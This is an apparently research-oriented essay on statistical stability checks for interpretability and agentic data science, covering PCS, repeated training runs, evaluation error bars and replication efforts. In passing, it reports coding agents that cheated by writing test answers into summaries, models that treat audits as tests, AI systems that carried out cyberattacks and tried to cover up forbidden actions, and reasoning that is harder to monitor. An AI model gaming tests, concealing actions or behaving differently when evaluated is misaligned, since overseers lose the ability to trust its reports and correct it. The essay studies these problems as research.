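Since 2024, language models have begun to carry out whole data analyses as agents, writing and running their own code. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) applies PCS to these analyses. Singh and Gao worked on it with Yu's group at Berkeley, after working with Yu on generative causal testing, the method that checked explanations in a brain scanner.

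The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether soccer players with darker skin receive more red cards. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). It analysed each dataset 100 times under changes that shouldn't matter, such as adding irrelevant columns, replacing column names with generic labels, or telling the agent that the user expected a yes. It then analysed 100 versions in which the researchers had also shuffled every column, so that no real relationship remained.

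A yes had to pass two checks. The average answer on the real data had to be significantly above 50, and the answers on real and shuffled data had to differ clearly. The second check uses the overlap between the two distributions of answers:

overlap = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx

An overlap of 0 means the agent answers completely differently when the relationships are gone, and 1 means it answers the same way. The researchers required a value below 0.2.

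Five datasets passed both checks and six failed at least one, although every dataset produced a yes in at least one run. In five of those six, the average answer was below 50, so most users would have got a no. For these five, the checks mainly protect users from an unlucky single run. The sixth dataset, on Californian schools, is more worrying. Its average answer was 55.8, significantly above 50, but the overlap was 0.28, so the agent's yes may not have come from the data.

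In one of the changes, the researchers swapped column names but left the written descriptions correct, and an analyst might reasonably object that real data rarely arrive like that. Still, the usual alternative, asking the agent how sure it is, did badly. When a second agent estimated how often a repeat analysis would give a more positive answer, its estimates correlated with the true rate at 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data. Most datasets settled into their final category within five runs, so a basic check needn't take many runs.

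Some work goes further and treats AI agents as the audience. *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used coding agents to invent statistical models that predict well and that a language model can understand from a printed summary. In one test, the language model is given the summary y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01 and must calculate the prediction when x₀ = 2 and the other values are 0 (the answer is 5.97). One of the new models predicted almost as well as the best existing model, and the language model passed 71% of the tests on the new model's summaries, compared with 17% on the existing model's.

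Some agents cheated by writing answers to the tests into the summaries. The researchers caught this because they had kept 157 of their 200 tests hidden, and the cheating models scored much lower on those. They got similar results when they repeated the scoring with two other language models and with reworded prompts. In a separate trial, giving the new models to four data-analysis agents improved the agents' scores by 8% to 73%, though a language model did the grading. The work keeps the 2019 idea of relevance to an audience, though the audience is new, and it still checks whether results depend on incidental choices.

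*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) takes the conversational idea in another direction and proposes that language models should teach people new concepts the models have learned. That would make it even more important to know whether what a model teaches changes with the question it is asked.

### Whether fluent explanations need more stability checks

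A saliency map depends on the model, the input and the method. With a fixed formula, a researcher who repeats the calculation gets the same map. A written explanation also depends on how the user phrases the question and what came earlier in the conversation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that the same model can give different answers and explanations to an identical prompt, and argues that existing tests of faithfulness overlook this. Written explanations therefore need stability checks that saliency maps didn't, although none of these studies compared the two directly. The need is greater because someone who reads one confident explanation can't see the others that the model might have written.

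Some explanations may vary less than this suggests. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), changing the prompt format made little difference to which explanation method ranked best. But the ranking could stay the same while the content of individual explanations changed.

Some variation in a model's explanations is also legitimate. "Why did you refuse this loan?" and "What would have to change for you to approve it?" are different questions and may need different answers. A fair check keeps the decision and the meaning of the question fixed, and compares the reasons given rather than their wording. Having the model choose from a fixed list of reasons makes the comparison easier, but prevents the model from giving a reason that nobody thought to include.

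Suppose a bank asks a model in 20 equivalent ways why it refused a loan, and the model names income 18 times and the applicant's postcode twice. Income is the stable explanation, but the bank should then test it by changing each factor in turn and running the application again. If a new postcode reverses the decision and a higher income doesn't, the stable explanation was wrong, and the two answers that named the postcode were more useful.

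## Whether foundation models make dataset-level statistics obsolete

The bank can list its own loan applications and test the model's reasons on a sample of them. The company that built the model has no such list, because other customers use the same model to write code, translate letters or summarize medical records. Statisticians usually start from a dataset that represents a defined population, which may not make sense for a model with no defined use.

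### An argument assembled from four premises

The case for calling dataset-level statistics obsolete rests on four premises:

1. The training data are vast and mostly secret, so outsiders can't say what population the model learned from.
2. Developers can afford to train a frontier model only once, so nobody can test stability by retraining it on altered data.
3. People use the model for anything they like, so there is no population of prompts to sample.
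4. One general model now does the work of many specialized ones, so methods designed for one dataset and one question have lost their purpose.

Each premise has serious support. Su (2025) notes in *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?* that even developers who publish a model's weights almost never disclose its training data. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) describe in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* training runs so large that developers can do them only once. Alaa and Yu (2024) observe in *Veridical Data Science for Medical Foundation Models* that a clinical study starts with a specific question about a defined group of patients, whereas the developer of a foundation model starts with neither. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) take seriously in *TabPFN* the idea that there may one day be "one model to rule them all", which they say contradicts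 the usual statistical practice of building a separate model for each problem.

None of these authors concludes that dataset statistics are obsolete. Su argues that language models need more statistics, and Alaa and Yu adapt the PCS principles to foundation models. The full argument for obsolescence is a reconstruction from premises that different people hold separately, and it deserves an answer because those premises are largely true.

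The conclusion seems to follow partly because "dataset" can mean two things. Secrecy and the cost of retraining limit what researchers can do with the training data. But researchers who explain a finished model mostly work with a different dataset, the prompts they test it on, which they can resample as often as they like.

### What secrecy prevents

Under PCS, analysts should test a model on data that at least come from the same source as the training data. If the source is secret, nobody outside the company can tell whether a test prompt resembles the training data or was part of it. If it was part of it, the model may be reproducing a memorized answer. Users can partly avoid this problem by testing on material from their own setting, such as patient notes written after the model's training ended. Other checks don't need the training data. Méloux and colleagues' bootstrap of circuits, for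 example, needed only the model and a set of prompts.

Secrecy does more harm when researchers want to know why a model fails. Zhang and colleagues studied TabPFN, a transformer with about 7 million parameters that reads a whole table of numbers as its prompt and predicts missing entries. Its developers trained it on roughly 130 million artificial datasets. When they gave it data in which 100 features all mattered equally, Zhang and colleagues found that it predicted much worse than ordinary least squares, the standard textbook method, and that more data didn't help.

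The researchers suspect that TabPFN's artificial training datasets contained few cases of this kind, but they can't check because the datasets are proprietary. They found the failure without the training data, by generating test data from a known rule and measuring the errors, but they would have needed the training data to explain it. They tested the second version of TabPFN, and newer versions may behave differently.

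### Claims about a model and claims about its training

Retraining matters only for some claims. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish a single trained model, which they call an artifact, from the procedure that produced it. They trained 25 copies of the language model BERT, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Training each copy took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's AI chips.

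One experiment measured how strongly each copy linked "he" and "she" to 60 occupations, and correlated the results with the shares of men and women in those jobs in the United States. A correlation of 0 means a copy's gender associations are unrelated to those shares, and 1 means they follow the shares perfectly. The copies were about equally accurate on the task, at 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points, but their correlations ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7.

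A company that uses the copy with a correlation of 0.1 doesn't need to know about the other 24. A researcher who had only that copy and reported that BERT's training produces little gender bias would be badly wrong. The researcher's claim is about the average over all random starts, which Sellam and colleagues estimate as

θ̂ = (1/n) × [L(s₁) + L(s₂) + … + L(sₙ)]

L(s) is the measured score of the copy that started from random seed s, and n is the number of copies. A researcher can calculate this average from a single copy but can't tell how much another copy's score might differ.

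Sellam and colleagues then trained each copy a little longer on text in which they had randomly swapped "he" and "she". The average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261, a drop that would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.001). They also trained 25 new copies on such text from scratch to see whether that reduced the bias further. They judged the difference with a version of the bootstrap that can redraw the models, the occupations or both.

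| What the bootstrap redraws | Estimated further change in correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Models and occupations | −0.064 | 0.132 |
| Models only | −0.070 | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 |

An analysis that treats the 60 occupations as the only ones that matter shows a clear improvement, but one that allows for other occupations as well as other models does not. Training more copies of a model therefore doesn't make up for a small set of test cases.

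BERT is small and old, but later sets of repeated runs show a similar mixture of stability and variation. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, giving ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was mostly consistent between runs of the same size, but agreement on individual questions was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5%. Two models can therefore have the same test score but answer many questions differently.

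Two of the ten runs at the largest size had sudden jumps in training error and ended with lower scores. A developer who trains a model once would notice such jumps but couldn't tell how often the same procedure produces them.

Larger models may depend less on the random seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models that differed only in their seed. Late in training, only the larger models' predictions became more alike again. Predictions also matched more closely for common words than for rare ones. This is mildly encouraging for frontier models, but similar outputs don't establish similar mechanisms, as shown by the 85 different circuits that all computed XOR.

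The evidence for the claim about name-mover heads is suggestive. Van der Wal and colleagues cite work by Tigges and others, who saw such heads emerge at a similar stage of training in Pythia models of different sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues leave it to future work to examine how circuits form in each of their repeated runs.

### Substitutes for retraining

Cost has stopped researchers from repeating training runs when they wanted to, even for models far cheaper than frontier models. According to *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the original Pythia models, training with 25 random seeds would have cost about $10 million, so the team trained one copy of each model.

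König and colleagues examine what researchers do instead. They define the effect of a change a to a training recipe ψ as

τ = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

The effect τ is the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it. The outcome y might be a test score or how often the model refuses harmful requests. Measuring τ directly would take many full training runs, and each way of avoiding those runs relies on an assumption that may be false.

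| Substitute | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models | Train many small models and extrapolate | The effect is the same at full size or changes predictably with size |
| A cheaper change | Train a finished model further on new documents instead of starting again | Documents seen at the end have the same effect as documents seen along the way |
| Comparison of public models | Relate published training choices to test scores | The models don't also differ in some other way that affects the scores |
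| Many experiments in one run | Include some documents at random, leave out others, and compare the model's behaviour on the two groups | Training on one document doesn't change behaviour on another |

Extrapolating from smaller models has sometimes worked well. König and colleagues cite a team that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models that took a thousandth of the computing power. But other researchers found that altering other settings changed the conclusions about which training data to use. Researchers also can't use small models to study a behaviour that appears only above a certain size. The only sure way to check an extrapolation is to train the large model.

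Experiments that further train a finished model can give misleading results even when the model is full size. To study whether models leak private data, researchers often train a finished model on that data several times. During normal training, a model typically sees a document once and often forgets it if it came early, so these experiments tend to exaggerate how much a model would leak.

König and colleagues wrote about training choices in general, not interpretability, but their analysis applies to any explanation that refers to training. Suppose a laboratory claims that a particular batch of training documents caused its model to develop a feature for deception. Switching the feature off would test what it does, but not where it came from. To test its origin, the laboratory would have to train without those documents or use one of the substitutes.

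The obsolescence argument is largely right about resampling training data. Almost no one can do this for a frontier model, and claims about what its training generally produces rest on assumptions that are hard to check. But most interpretation claims are about the existing model rather than what its training generally produces.

### Error bars for a fixed model

A claim about one fixed model can still need statistics, because researchers can test the claim on only some of the prompts it covers. Test scores are the simplest example. Su cites work on measuring their reliability, including Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which treats the questions in a test as a sample from a larger, unseen population.

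Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 independent questions correctly. The standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 77.5% to 82.5%. The model's weights are the same for every question, but the score is still uncertain because another 1,000 questions would have given a somewhat different one.

Random generation adds more variation, because a language model normally picks each word at random according to its probabilities. Zheng (2026), in *Probing the Stochastic Machine*, describes two answers to the same prompt as draws from one distribution. If a researcher asks n questions K times each, and pᵢ is the model's chance of answering question i correctly, the variance of the average score is

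[Var(pᵢ) + E(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / K] / n

The first term comes from differences between questions and the second from chance in generating the answers. Suppose the model always answers 60% of the questions correctly and answers the other 40% correctly half the time. The average is again 80%, and the two terms are 0.06 and 0.10. Asking each question once gives a margin of about 2.5 points either way. Asking each one ten times reduces the margin to 1.6 points, but further repetition can't reduce it below 1.5 without more questions.

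A researcher can remove the second term by having the model always choose the most probable next word. The score then describes the model only under that setting, which people may not use. Patching results contain only the first kind of variation, but the written explanations in the last section contain both.

This formula assumes that the questions are independent, which they often aren't. If the 1,000 questions come from 100 passages with ten questions each, and the model tends to get all ten right or all ten wrong, the test gives little more information than 100 independent questions would. If the ten results always match, the margin grows from 2.5 to nearly 8 points. Interpretability research has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues' 100,000 sentences about names came from only 15 templates, so for a claim about sentences with other structures, the effective sample size is closer to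 15.

The usual formula for standard error is also unreliable on very small tests. It gives zero for a model that answers all 20 questions correctly, although a model that is right only 86% of the time would do this in about one test out of 20.

A statistician in Yu's tradition might still distrust these error bars. People write test questions to be interesting or difficult and rarely draw them at random, so the larger population they are supposed to represent may be as imaginary as the probability models behind many p-values. The error bars measure only the uncertainty from choosing these questions rather than others like them, so a hospital can't use them to predict how the model will do on its patients.

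### Choosing a population when none is given

Naming a population is more important for a general-purpose model because its uses are so open-ended. Suppose a model answers 95% of short questions correctly and 60% of long ones. Its accuracy is 91.5% for a user whose questions are 90% short, and 67% for one whose questions are 80% long. Neither figure is the model's true accuracy, and anyone who reports a single number has chosen a mix of questions, even if they don't state it.

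Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, build this choice into their definition of an explanation. In ordinary statistics, a statistic reduces a large dataset to a few numbers, as an average does. They argue that an explanation does the same to a function, such as a trained model. They write it as

F(f, D, x)

where f is the model, D is a probability distribution over inputs and x is a particular input. The result is one number or a short list. The average error of a model is a statistic of this kind, and so is a score for how much each word in a prompt affected the answer.

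Bordt and colleagues extend the idea to mechanistic interpretability. They argue that older methods apply one fixed statistic to every model, while mechanistic researchers look for a statistic that reveals something about one fixed model. In both cases, Bordt and colleagues want to know what specific question researchers can answer with the statistic. They note that different methods for scoring feature importance give very different results for the same prediction, so the methods can't all be measuring what people mean by "important".

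This supports the statistical side less than the word "statistic" might suggest, because some of these quantities, such as the effect of patching one head on one pair of prompts, involve no sampling. Uncertainty arises only when F averages over D and the researcher has just a sample from D.

A user of a general model can often specify D quite well. A hospital might choose the discharge notes its doctors wrote in the past year, and a software company might choose the requests its programmers made last month. A developer can't do this for all customers at once, but it can test several named populations and report the results separately. Readers can then look for the population closest to their own use.

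The objection is much stronger where safety is concerned. If a model shows no harmful behaviour on 3,000 prompts drawn at random from a population, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate in that population is about 0.1%. With a million such prompts a day, that could still mean 1,000 daily failures. People who write jailbreaks also search for prompts that work, so an average over ordinary prompts is a poor guide to what they will find. A claim that no prompt will produce a certain behaviour calls for a deliberate search for failures or, where possible, a proof, rather than a sample average.

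### Whether general models replace statistical methods

TabPFN provides some of the best evidence that one general model can replace specialized ones. Zhang and colleagues compared it with methods that statisticians had recently published in leading journals. In one comparison, they estimated how much different people benefit from a treatment, using 54 simulated settings with 100 training datasets each. A method built on TabPFN had the lowest typical error in every setting.

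If results like this hold up, analysts may well stop designing a new method for every problem. But Zhang and colleagues established the result with ordinary dataset-level statistics. They defined populations, drew repeated samples from them and compared the errors. The same approach revealed the case in which 100 features mattered equally. A model used for more tasks needs testing on more populations, even if its users no longer choose a method themselves.

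Su argues that language models are themselves statistical models. They learn patterns from data, and their answers vary at random. This randomness is a good reason to use statistics when studying what a model writes, but a weaker reason to use them when studying its internal calculations, which a researcher can repeat exactly.

Su's other argument, which bears more directly on interpretability, compares physics with biology. Physicists can often predict a system from known laws, while biologists depend more on statistical inference because they understand less of the mechanism. Su expects the study of language models to remain more like biology because the models are enormous, there is no single correct design to theorize about, and developers replace the best models faster than anyone can explain them. Su describes the results of mechanistic interpretability so far as often local or partial.

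Researchers who study circuits could reply that better tools may prove this forecast wrong, and that they aren't looking for laws like those of physics. Even if they succeed, though, they will probably still need statistics, because most of their findings about mechanisms are averages over prompts. The choice Su describes between mechanistic and statistical analysis is therefore less sharp in practice.

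### Adapting PCS to foundation models

Alaa and Yu agree that foundation models disrupt the usual way of analysing data. In a traditional medical study, one team can choose the patients, clean the records, fit the model and document its decisions. With a foundation model, a technology company makes the early choices and a hospital makes the later ones, often without knowing what the company did. Alaa and Yu propose dividing the work of PCS between the company and the hospital.

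For predictability, they recommend that developers disclose their data, algorithms, prompt design and criteria for release, much as drug makers do to the US Food and Drug Administration. Developers should also maintain a growing collection of difficult medical cases and invite outside researchers to look for failures before release. Tasks such as summarizing a patient's notes have no simple measure of accuracy, so the people who design the tests need to understand how doctors work.

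The main computability problem is that hospitals can't afford to retrain these models. Alaa and Yu call for more efficient methods and for computing resources that comply with patient privacy law. They also suggest using well-tested medical simulations where a real test isn't possible.

For stability, Alaa and Yu want developers to vary each of their decisions as far as their computing budget allows, and to tell users what changed. Users should report how much the output depends on the wording of their prompts. These checks are meant to test what Alaa and Yu call the "scientific null hypothesis", that the model does not significantly improve patients' outcomes or inform clinical decisions.

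That hypothesis answers the worry about undefined populations well, because a particular hospital's patients are a population in the ordinary sense. The hospital could test it without seeing any training data, by comparing patients treated with and without the model's help. The proposals for developers are less secure because they depend on companies cooperating, and for a frontier model "as far as the budget allows" might mean no repeated training at all. Alaa and Yu offer a short programme and no experiments, so they leave open how much of it a real developer could carry out.

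Zheng adapts the same principles for users in a set of classroom exercises. In one, students repeatedly ask a chatbot for 30 random digits and count the results. Certain digits, such as 7, come up too often, and long sequences have too few repeats. This isn't the even distribution the user asked for, though the pattern can persist from one run to the next and so may look stable. Zheng therefore applies predictability to the whole distribution of answers, not to any single answer. Zheng uses computability to mean knowing the chatbot's technical limits, for example that a model may lose the early part of a long conversation.

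Some lawyers propose asking language models what the words in a contract ordinarily mean. Zheng cites critics who found that the answers change with the model and the prompt. Repeating and rewording the question more often would measure that instability. But the critics also object that the model estimates which words are likely to follow in text like its training data, which is not the same as legal meaning. A court could ask a thousand times and get a very narrow error bar without learning what the contract legally means.

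## Which checks can be run on frontier models, and what laboratories report

Few developers could afford to train a frontier model twice to check its stability, but many other checks cost very little. Most of them require access to the model's internals, which usually only the developer has.

| Check | What it requires | Who can run it on a closed model | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded or newly drawn prompts | A text interface for answers and written reasons, the weights for circuits and features | Anyone for answers and reasons, otherwise the developer | One run per prompt |
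| Random directions in place of the one under study | The ability to change activations | The developer | A few dozen repeats of the experiment |
| Shuffled labels | Saved activations | The developer | Refitting a small classifier |
| A second interpretation tool, trained from another random seed | A large store of activations | The developer | Training the tool again |
| Comparison across checkpoints | Copies of the weights saved during training | The developer | Repeating the analysis on each copy |
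| Full retraining | The training data, code and hardware | The developer | Another training run |

If a developer has released a model's weights, outsiders can run the first four checks. They can compare checkpoints only if the developer has released those too, as with the Pythia and OLMo models. With a closed model, an outsider can reword a question and see whether the model gives a different reason, but can't see whether the same features were active.

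Developers could give outsiders more access without publishing the weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers share the activations they collect. An outsider could use these to resample the prompts or shuffle the labels, but not to try a new intervention. Developers could also invite outsiders to test their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, tested the model's ability to do AI research and reached findings consistent with the company's own. A similar arrangement could cover experiments on a model's internals. OpenAI has discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, the interpretability company, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. If OpenAI acquired Goodfire, Goodfire's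 checks on OpenAI's models would no longer be independent.

### What the cheap checks cost

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that good statistical practice need not take much computation, even on large models. Methods that explain a trained network need no retraining, and several null models take a single run of the network or less. To build these null models, a researcher can randomly rotate the activations at one layer, give one block of layers new random weights, or scramble the inputs. The bootstrap can reuse saved activations.

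A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a researcher takes a study with 129 prompts of about 200 tokens each, repeats its intervention with 20 random directions as well as the original one, and tries everything with five wordings of each prompt. That makes 129 × 21 × 5 = 13,545 runs, or about 2.7 million tokens. By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training takes six. If the developer trained the model on 10 trillion tokens, these runs would take about one eleven-millionth of the training computation, regardless of the model's size. The researcher's time, and the software for intervening on a model that runs on many chips at once, would probably cost more than the computation.

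Searching for a circuit with exact patching may take millions of runs, so Singh and colleagues' concern about the cost of running large models applies more to such searches than to checks on an existing finding. Training a second sparse autoencoder falls between the two in compute. It is worthwhile when a claim depends on a particular feature, because autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different features.

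The easiest check to run may be useless for the claim being tested. Suppose a researcher trains a linear classifier to detect deception from one layer's activations. If the researcher rotates the activations at random and retrains the classifier, it will score the same, because a rotation preserves all the distances and angles between activations. The same rotation is a good control for the claim that a single neuron detects deception, because no single coordinate should detect it as well after the rotation as that neuron did before.

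### A refusal feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In a short note on early results from Anthropic's interpretability team, published in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how a stated intention to cause harm affects answers to multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-option questions. When they added a sentence to each question saying that the user would do something harmful with the answer, the model's accuracy fell to 48.1%.

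The researchers traced the fall to certain attention heads, which attended less to the correct option because features that detect harm interacted with features related to refusal. The number of correct answers had dropped from 129 to 62. When the researchers turned down a single refusal feature, it rose to about 120, an accuracy of 93%.

Goel and colleagues also tested rival explanations, including the possibility that the model took the wrong answer to be true in a harmful context. An accuracy of 48.1% is ambiguous because guessing would give 50%. The model could be deliberately choosing the wrong answer on about half the questions, or it could be unable to use the right answer and choosing almost at random.

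If the 129 questions are a random sample from some larger set, the 95% confidence interval for the 93% runs from about 87% to 96%. That interval doesn't cover other ways of expressing harmful intent or questions with more options. It also doesn't correct for selection, which would exaggerate the effect if the researchers chose the feature by how well it worked on these same questions. Steering with random features of the same strength would test for a general disruption, and trying the chosen feature on new questions would address selection. Both checks fit easily within the small budget calculated above.

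Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting, not as a mature paper. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes an exemption for exploratory work that covers such notes, but the exemption should no longer apply when somebody uses the result to support a decision, such as by citing the refusal feature as evidence that a safeguard works.

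### How often Claude treats a situation as a test

Evidence in a system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model, bears more directly on decisions. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines one such result for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour. A judge then scored the evidence that the model was internally treating the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more out of 10 meant that readings from inside the model connected this awareness to a concrete choice or action.

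Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of its transcripts. Among other recent Anthropic models, Opus 5.5 did so on 36%, Mythos 5.1 on 35% and Opus 5 on 32%. How much these differences mean depends partly on the number of transcripts. The 7-point gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 would have a margin of error of nearly 7 points with 400 independent transcripts per model, and about 3 points with 2,000. The margin would be wider if many transcripts came from variations on the same few scenarios.

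According to cheema, the system card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Its wording also makes it hard to tell how common the awareness was. Anthropic may have measured the effect on behaviour without reporting it in the card.

The missing number matters because a score of 6 is a judgement that the model's awareness and its choice were connected, not a measurement of what the model would have done without the awareness. Anthropic could find out by subtracting a pattern associated with recognizing tests, as researchers did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It would also need to subtract random patterns of the same size to see how much of the change came from the disturbance alone.

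With little extra work, Anthropic could run a control on the scoring by giving the investigator each transcript along with internal readings from a different one. If the judge still gave 6 or more about as often, the scores would mostly reflect the text of the transcripts rather than the internal readings. Having a second judge score the same transcripts would show how much the 43% depends on the choice of judge.

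### From attribution graphs to a description of the whole model

In 2025 Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which map how features affect one another and the output when a model responds to a particular prompt. Each graph supports claims about that prompt alone. To describe a model in general, a researcher would want connections that hold for every prompt, and would naturally look for them in the weights.

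*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains why connections between features are hard to interpret. From a model's weights, researchers can calculate virtual weights, which measure the direct effect that one feature would have on another in any context where both appear. But a model packs many features into a limited number of dimensions, so unrelated features can have a large virtual weight between them. The paper calls such connections "interference weights" when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

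In its attribution graph work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic found that many virtual weights went unused across millions of tokens because the two features each weight connects were never active together. It suggested that these were interference weights, but "without further evidence", according to Turner and colleagues. They therefore trained a single-layer transformer, small enough to break down into its virtual weights, and scored each weight by how much it changed the model's outputs and whether it helped or harmed them.

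Publishing such a correction and then running the experiment is good practice for a laboratory, but a result in a one-layer model can't confirm the suggestion about Haiku. The earlier work is also relevant to the argument that full access to a network makes statistics unnecessary. Anthropic had every weight in Haiku and could calculate the connections exactly, but it needed data on which features are active together in real text to tell which connections mattered. Those data are a sample, so a connection that went unused in millions of tokens might still matter in a rare kind of prompt.

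### What laboratories now want from interpretability

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them down into interpretable components, but has moved over the past year towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind had announced a similar move a year earlier.

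One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's finding helps explain why developers may need to examine a model's internals, but it is about the text a model produces and isn't evidence about those internals.

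Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. In September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, citing uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Lindsey says investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what about its situation led to the decision.

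These uses need different kinds of evidence. An investigator who asks why a model took one action should check that a second interpretation tool gives the same answer, but doesn't need a sample of other incidents. A developer that monitors a model's activations in everyday use should test the monitor on many kinds of text and report false alarms. Lindsey also hopes to predict how training will affect the alignment of future models. Such a prediction is the hardest of the three to check because it is a claim about the training procedure.

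Research with a practical goal still needs controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce impressive results when there is no real effect, if it has no null model or estimate of uncertainty. For example, a monitor that catches 95% of bad transcripts may be detecting only certain words, in which case a simple text filter would work as well.

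### Replication by other researchers

Outsiders can't rerun Anthropic's experiments on Claude, but they can sometimes try the same method on another model. One such method is the Jacobian lens, Anthropic's tool for reading which concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers. It measures how small changes in a layer would affect later parts of the network and averages the result over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions give noisy measurements that spoil the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, averages each group separately and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings.

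They have released their code and the lenses, with an online demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. Anyone with suitable hardware can now change the number of groups, or drop the filter that removes spurious words, and check whether the readings hold up. Such checks test the method, but not what Anthropic finds when it uses the method on Claude. Barez and colleagues have also published notebooks that reproduce key findings from the methods in their survey.

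Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) think the field needs a more organized system. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, they describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods prevented a direct comparison of the results. A reader of only one of the first two studies would have had no reason to doubt it.

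One proposal is a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments, criticisms and partial results at any time. Much of this knowledge is now scattered across forums, chat servers and private messages. The platform would also record which claims depend on which others. For example, Goel and colleagues' analysis of refusal used a dictionary of features from an earlier Anthropic study, so anyone who found a fault in that dictionary would know to recheck the refusal result.

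Over time, the best practices on the platform would become guidelines. The proposed examples overlap considerably with the statistical checks discussed so far. They include running a method on null models, patching with several kinds of prompt, and reporting failures as well as successes. Lan and colleagues, who give these examples, cite precedents such as MIAME, a 2001 standard for the minimum biologists should report about experiments measuring gene activity.

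Researchers may treat the guidelines as a checklist and mistake a pass for proof of quality. Lan and colleagues anticipate this and want the guidelines to be minimal and open to revision. They also say that nobody should trust the system until people have tested and refined it. Closed frontier models pose a harder problem, because reviewers on a public platform can criticize a developer's account of an experiment but can't repeat it.

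### What happens when someone runs the code

Reviewers often don't repeat experiments even when they could. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that runs a study's code as well as reading the written report. It checks whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, whether a rerun gives the same results, and whether the findings hold for new data or another model.

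The test covered 30 interpretability projects. AI agents had produced 10 by repeating established studies and 10 by investigating open questions, and people had written the other 10. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of whether their claims matched their evidence. Many failures came from missing packages or code that no longer matched the software it used, but others affected the result. In one project, a correlation came out as 0.72 instead of 0.66, and the agent found that the original analysis had used only some of the examples.

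AI agents produced two-thirds of the projects, so the 90% figure isn't an estimate for published papers. Bai and colleagues ran the evaluation three times and counted a check as failed if it failed in any run. If each run had a 5% chance of wrongly failing a sound project on some check, about 14% of sound projects would fail at least once in three runs.

Human experts found 87 problems in the same projects. The agent caught 67 of them and found 51 others. It agreed with the experts on more than 80% of the checks, but when it could not run code, agreement dropped to about 45%. The three experts were all authors of the study, and only one assessed each project, so it is unclear how often two independent experts would have agreed.

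The experts took an average of 2.2 hours per project, which is modest for a study that might influence a safety decision. Across hundreds of studies, that time becomes a serious burden, especially as AI agents make new studies easier to produce.

### Agents that repeat a study from its claim

In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave a system of agents only the central claim of each of 16 recent papers. Without the paper or its code, the system had to design its own experiment for each claim. This tests stability better than rerunning the original code because it also varies the prompts, methods and measures.

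Three human experts graded Mechanist's work, giving it 87.2% for use of data, 83.3% for experimental design, 92.2% for execution and 86.5% for analysis of results. It scored about 9% to 13% higher than Claude Code, a general coding agent. Its lowest score was 67.4%, on studies of model safety, where the stakes are arguably highest. Claude Code scored 48.2% on those studies.

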